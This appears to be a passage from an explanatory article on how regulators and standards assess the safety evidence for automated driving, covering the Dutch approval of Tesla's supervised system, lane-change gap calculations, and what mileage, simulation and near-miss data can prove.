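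Japan wants regulators to reconsider this for end-to-end systems. In an October 2026 paper, it acknowledges that such systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps. But it is concerned that outsiders can see little of how they decide, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may not find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes to identify the main issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and then amend the rules. Regulation 185 evidently has no such requirements yet.

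The safety case still creates an indirect demand for explanation. A manufacturer has to argue that it has found and dealt with the hazards, and that argument is shorter when it rests on a readable condition than on a large set of test results. But this advantage is practical, and a company with enough test results can do without it.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the people using them to interpret their output, but the Act exempts products under the EU's vehicle approval laws from direct application of this article and the Act's other main requirements. The Commission only has to take those requirements into account when it adopts future vehicle rules on AI safety components. Even then, Article 13 might not favour arbitration graphs over learned policies. A display that shows the planned turn could be enough for users to interpret the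 output, even if they can't trace how a network produced it.

### Four safety standards

Manufacturers also draw on voluntary standards to organise their evidence. The standards divide the ways a lane change can go wrong:

| Standard | What it addresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A memory error reduces the minimum gap |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise although nothing is broken | A low sun dazzles the camera, which misses a motorcycle |
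| ISO/PAS 8800 | Weaknesses in AI components, including their training data | The training data contains few motorcycles at night |
| UL 4600 | The content of a safety case for an autonomous vehicle | The argument about lane changes never mentions motorcycles |

ISO 26262 grades each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well people could control it. The highest grades call for the strictest development methods. Many of these methods, such as reviewing code and keeping components small, suit an arbitrator of a few hundred lines much better than a network with billions of parameters. ISO/PAS 8800 partly addresses this mismatch with guidance on data, training and evaluation. None of the four requires a particular architecture.

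### Tesla before the Dutch authority

Tesla's supervised system is the most prominent example of a European authority assessing end-to-end driving. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved it in April 2026 after more than 18 months of assessment and testing. Parts of the system departed from Regulation 171, so Tesla needed an exemption for new technology under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation. According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom, an applicant must demonstrate at least the level of safety that the existing rules provide. The approval is at first valid only in the country that grants it, but other member states can accept it.

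Tesla's file covered more than 400 requirements, over 4,500 test scenarios on tracks and more than 13,000 rides with customers, according to Electrek (2026). RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* gives the distance driven in Europe as 1.8 million kilometres. RDW itself made more than 1,000 test runs and spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads. It compared Tesla's data from cars with the system against data from recent Teslas without it, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics.

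All of this evidence is about how the system behaves, and RDW's explanation does not mention inspecting how the network decides. The main reason RDW gives for considering the system at least as safe as other driver assistance is that the car monitors the driver continuously and strictly. That is a sensible basis for approving a supervised system, but it would not apply to a Tesla without a driver.

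Outsiders can't check the comparison, because RDW treats much of the file as commercially sensitive. In June, independent researchers called the safety statistics Tesla had given RDW misleading marketing, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026), which cites Reuters. RDW denied that Tesla had supplied misleading data (NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026)). RDW's own test runs are a good reply, but without the data nobody else can tell how much of the result depends on those runs. A readable driving system would not have changed this, since its thresholds could be trade secrets too.

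In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, also asked whether RDW had tested the system in other member states and how it had established that the system was equally safe on their roads. This matters especially for a learned system, because a network may react differently to road markings and signs that are rare in its training data.

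The case then moved to a committee of national experts in Brussels:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2026 | The committee meets without voting |
| 1 September | Tesla reports 4.1 times fewer collisions with the system than in manually driven Teslas in five European countries |
| October | The committee again meets without voting |
| 3 November | RDW announces that it has approved changes to the system, which is now called Tesla Assisted Driving |
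| 4 December | France is reported to support approval |
| 15 December | The committee may vote |

Tesla's September figure comes from Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote*. Like the company's US statistics, it measures the system and an attentive driver together. If drivers switch the system off in difficult traffic, the comparison also favours the system.

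The most visible change in November was to the speed offset, a setting that lets the driver tell the car to exceed the speed limit. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the maximum offset fell from 50% to 10%. On a road with a 50 km/h limit, the car could previously drive at up to 75 km/h and can now reach 55. Sweden's transport administration had wanted Tesla to remove the feature, and TechCentral.ie describes the cap as a compromise with Germany. The governments could negotiate over this limit because it is a single number set outside the network. They could not have negotiated the same way over the smallest gap the car accepts when it changes lanes, unless Tesla has a separate check for it.

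Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France had objected to the system as it stood but now plans to vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). The Commission still requires safety-related changes before an EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*. If the committee rejects the application, the Dutch approval lapses after six months, and the national approvals in nearly a dozen other countries lapse with it.

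A yes would affect more than Tesla, because the Commission would then have to propose changes to Regulation 171 so that the general rules permit the new technology, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. ETSC objects that the experts would in effect set policy on assisted driving behind closed doors.

### One claim and two kinds of evidence

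Suppose that a safety case contains the claim "the car does not start a lane change into an unsafe gap". The manufacturer first has to define an unsafe gap. UN Regulation 79, on steering, has a formula for lane changes that a driver requests on motorways. If v is the car's speed and u the higher speed of the vehicle approaching from behind, the gap must be at least

S = (u − v) · 0.4 + (u − v)² / (2 · 3) + v · 1

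in metres, with speeds in metres per second. The formula assumes that the other driver starts to brake 0.4 seconds after the lane change begins, brakes gently at 3 metres per second squared, and ends up one second behind the car.

In Orzechowski's simulated collision, the car was travelling at 5.1 metres per second and the other car at 7.1. The formula gives

S = 0.8 + 0.7 + 5.1 = 6.6 metres,

but the gap was 5.8 metres. A lane-change component with this minimum would not have started at that point, even though the formula was written for faster roads.

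With an arbitration graph, the argument has two steps. An arbitrator gives control to a component that was not already active only if its invocation condition is true. The invocation condition of Change Lane is true only if the measured gap is at least S. So whenever a lane change starts,

measured gap ≥ S.

Engineers can prove the first step once for the arbitrator's code, although Orzechowski and colleagues wrote only that such a proof should be possible. They can check the second step by reading a short piece of code and testing it on either side of the limit, for instance with gaps of 6.5 and 6.7 metres. If the condition is wrong, the verifier is a further safeguard, as long as its assumptions about other road users hold.

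The conclusion is about the measured gap, which may differ from the real gap that the claim is about. If the distance may be wrong by 1 metre and the other car's speed by 1 metre per second, the car has to calculate S for a speed of 8.1 metres per second and add a metre to be safe despite both errors. This raises the minimum gap from 6.6 to 8.8 metres. Such a margin doesn't help if perception misses the other car altogether, because the condition is then true and the arbitrator starts the lane change, as proved.

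As worded, the claim also covers more than one component. The car might cross a lane marking during an emergency stop on a bend or under an operator's instructions. An inspector therefore has to look for every component that can move the car sideways, and a proof about Change Lane would not cover the others.

With an end-to-end policy, there is no condition to read, so the manufacturer has to test the claim as a whole. It can simulate lane changes with ten gaps, ten speeds for each car, five kinds of weather and four road shapes, which makes

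10 · 10 · 10 · 5 · 4 = 20,000 scenes.

Testing a policy in 20,000 simulated scenes is practical, and if the simulator produces camera images, the tests also cover perception. But a policy that passes every test could still fail in a scene whose conditions fall between those of two tested scenes, or when it encounters a vehicle type that none of them included.

Fleet data can be strong evidence for this claim because lane changes are common. By mid-June, RDW had counted nearly 40,000 Teslas that had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system. If they changed lanes once every 5 kilometres, they made about 4.8 million lane changes. Three million lane changes without an unsafe start would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in a million starts into an unsafe gap. However, the cars would measure the gaps with the same cameras they use to drive,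 so they would record a lane change in front of an undetected motorcycle as safe.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Graph: invocation condition | One minimum gap applies in every scene | Whether the minimum is large enough and the measurement right |
| Graph: unit tests | The code applies the minimum correctly to the tested inputs | Inputs that nobody tested |
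| Graph: proof of the arbitrator | A component cannot start against its condition | Whether the condition is right |
| Graph: verifier | A second check catches a faulty condition | Undetected vehicles, and drivers who break its assumptions |
| Policy: scenario tests | The whole system behaves safely in the tested scenes | Scenes between or outside the tested ones |
| Policy: fleet data | Unsafe starts are rare in ordinary traffic | Undetected vehicles, and mistakes that drivers prevented |
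| Policy: monitoring | New problems come to light after approval | The harm done before anyone notices |

A manufacturer with an arbitration graph still needs the last three kinds of evidence, mainly to support its perception. A manufacturer with an end-to-end policy can provide some of the first four by adding a separate check, as Nvidia and Waymo do. To close the gap that both designs share, testers need a measurement that doesn't come from the driving system, such as one from precise positioning equipment in both vehicles on a test track.

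### What mileage can prove

Companies often support broader claims with the distance their cars have driven. If fatal crashes occur independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is

P = e^(−r · m)

To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, the manufacturer needs a distance at which a system with rate r would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a death:

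e^(−r · m) = 0.05, so m = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this to automated driving in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used the US figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

m = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If one death occurs on the way, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. To estimate the rate to within 20%, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths, since

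1.96 / √96 ≈ 0.2

At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles.

The 1.8 million kilometres in the Dutch file are 1.1 million miles, or 0.4% of the 275 million. Even a system ten times as deadly as the average US driver would have an 89% chance of covering that distance without a death. For the 24 million kilometres that Dutch customers had driven by June, the chance would be 20%. These distances are therefore too short to show much about the risk of death, and RDW needed the other evidence in its file.

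RDW reports that the Dutch cars had no "relevant incidents" over those 24 million kilometres, but doesn't define the term in its explanation. If it includes every major collision, the result is impressive. Tesla's US figures show one major collision per 2.0 million miles for manually driven Teslas, so about seven would be normal over this distance. If the term covers only collisions that RDW attributes to the system, their absence is much weaker evidence.

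Tesla's worldwide fleet could cover 275 million miles within days or weeks, but only after release and with drivers who prevent some of the crashes. A company without a large customer fleet cannot cover that distance before approval.

### Simulation and near misses

Few engineers would try to prove safety by mileage alone. Their reply is that most miles are uneventful, and that tests can concentrate on the rest. If situation i occurs eᵢ times per mile and the system fails in a share pᵢ of cases, the overall failure rate is

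r = Σ eᵢ · pᵢ

Suppose that once every 100 miles, the car would benefit from changing lanes while another car is too close. If the target is fewer than one unsafe lane change started per 10 million miles in these situations, the system must fail in fewer than one of every 100,000 of them. Showing this takes about 300,000 such situations without a failure, or 30 million miles on the road. With enough computers, a company can simulate that many overnight.

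The saving depends on a complete list of situations and a realistic simulator. The double lane change on the Karlsruhe route and the fault behind Waymo's recall both arose from combinations that a list of single manoeuvres can omit. Simulated drivers may also behave better than real ones, and simulated images may lack the glare that blinds a real camera. Under Regulation 185, manufacturers must therefore show that their simulations are credible.

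Companies can also count less severe events. Kalra and Paddock give 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so the required distances are only 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million miles without a crash. Counting near misses reduces the required distance further. The European Commission has tested warning signs on SHRP2, a US collection of recorded human driving. It contains 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, so counting both gives almost five times as many events as counting crashes alone.

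The best indicator was the distance to the vehicle ahead, which scored 0.883, meaning that it ranks the crash as more dangerous in 88% of random pairs of a crash and a stretch of normal driving. A time-to-collision measure scored 0.832. Both are useful for spotting a trend, but the scores come from human drivers, for whom frequent near misses go together with frequent crashes. A driving system might keep a safe distance from every vehicle it detects and still hit the rare one it fails to detect, so its near misses could fall while its risk of a fatal crash stayed the same.

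### Evidence after an update

These calculations apply only if the system stays the same while the evidence accumulates. Strictly, a manufacturer that retrains its network every few weeks would have to start counting again each time. It can carry over some confidence if the new version performs as well on the old tests, but the formula gives no way to calculate how much.

RDW has responded by requiring monthly reports on Tesla's system, instead of the usual yearly ones, and can take measures if the reports show a problem. For AI in vehicles generally, the Netherlands has proposed that regulators audit how a company collects data, trains and tests models, and controls changes. It presents this as a way to avoid a new approval for every model update.

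The proposal is realistic about how often learned systems change, but a good process can still release a faulty version. Waymo had monitoring and a committee for urgent safety decisions, yet its August 2025 release introduced the fault that led to the school bus recall.

If the developer of an arbitration graph changes the minimum gap for lane changes, the proof of the arbitrator and the perception tests remain valid, so testers mainly have to repeat the lane-change tests. But replacing the perception network changes the inputs to every condition in the graph, so the evidence for all the manoeuvres has to be reviewed again.
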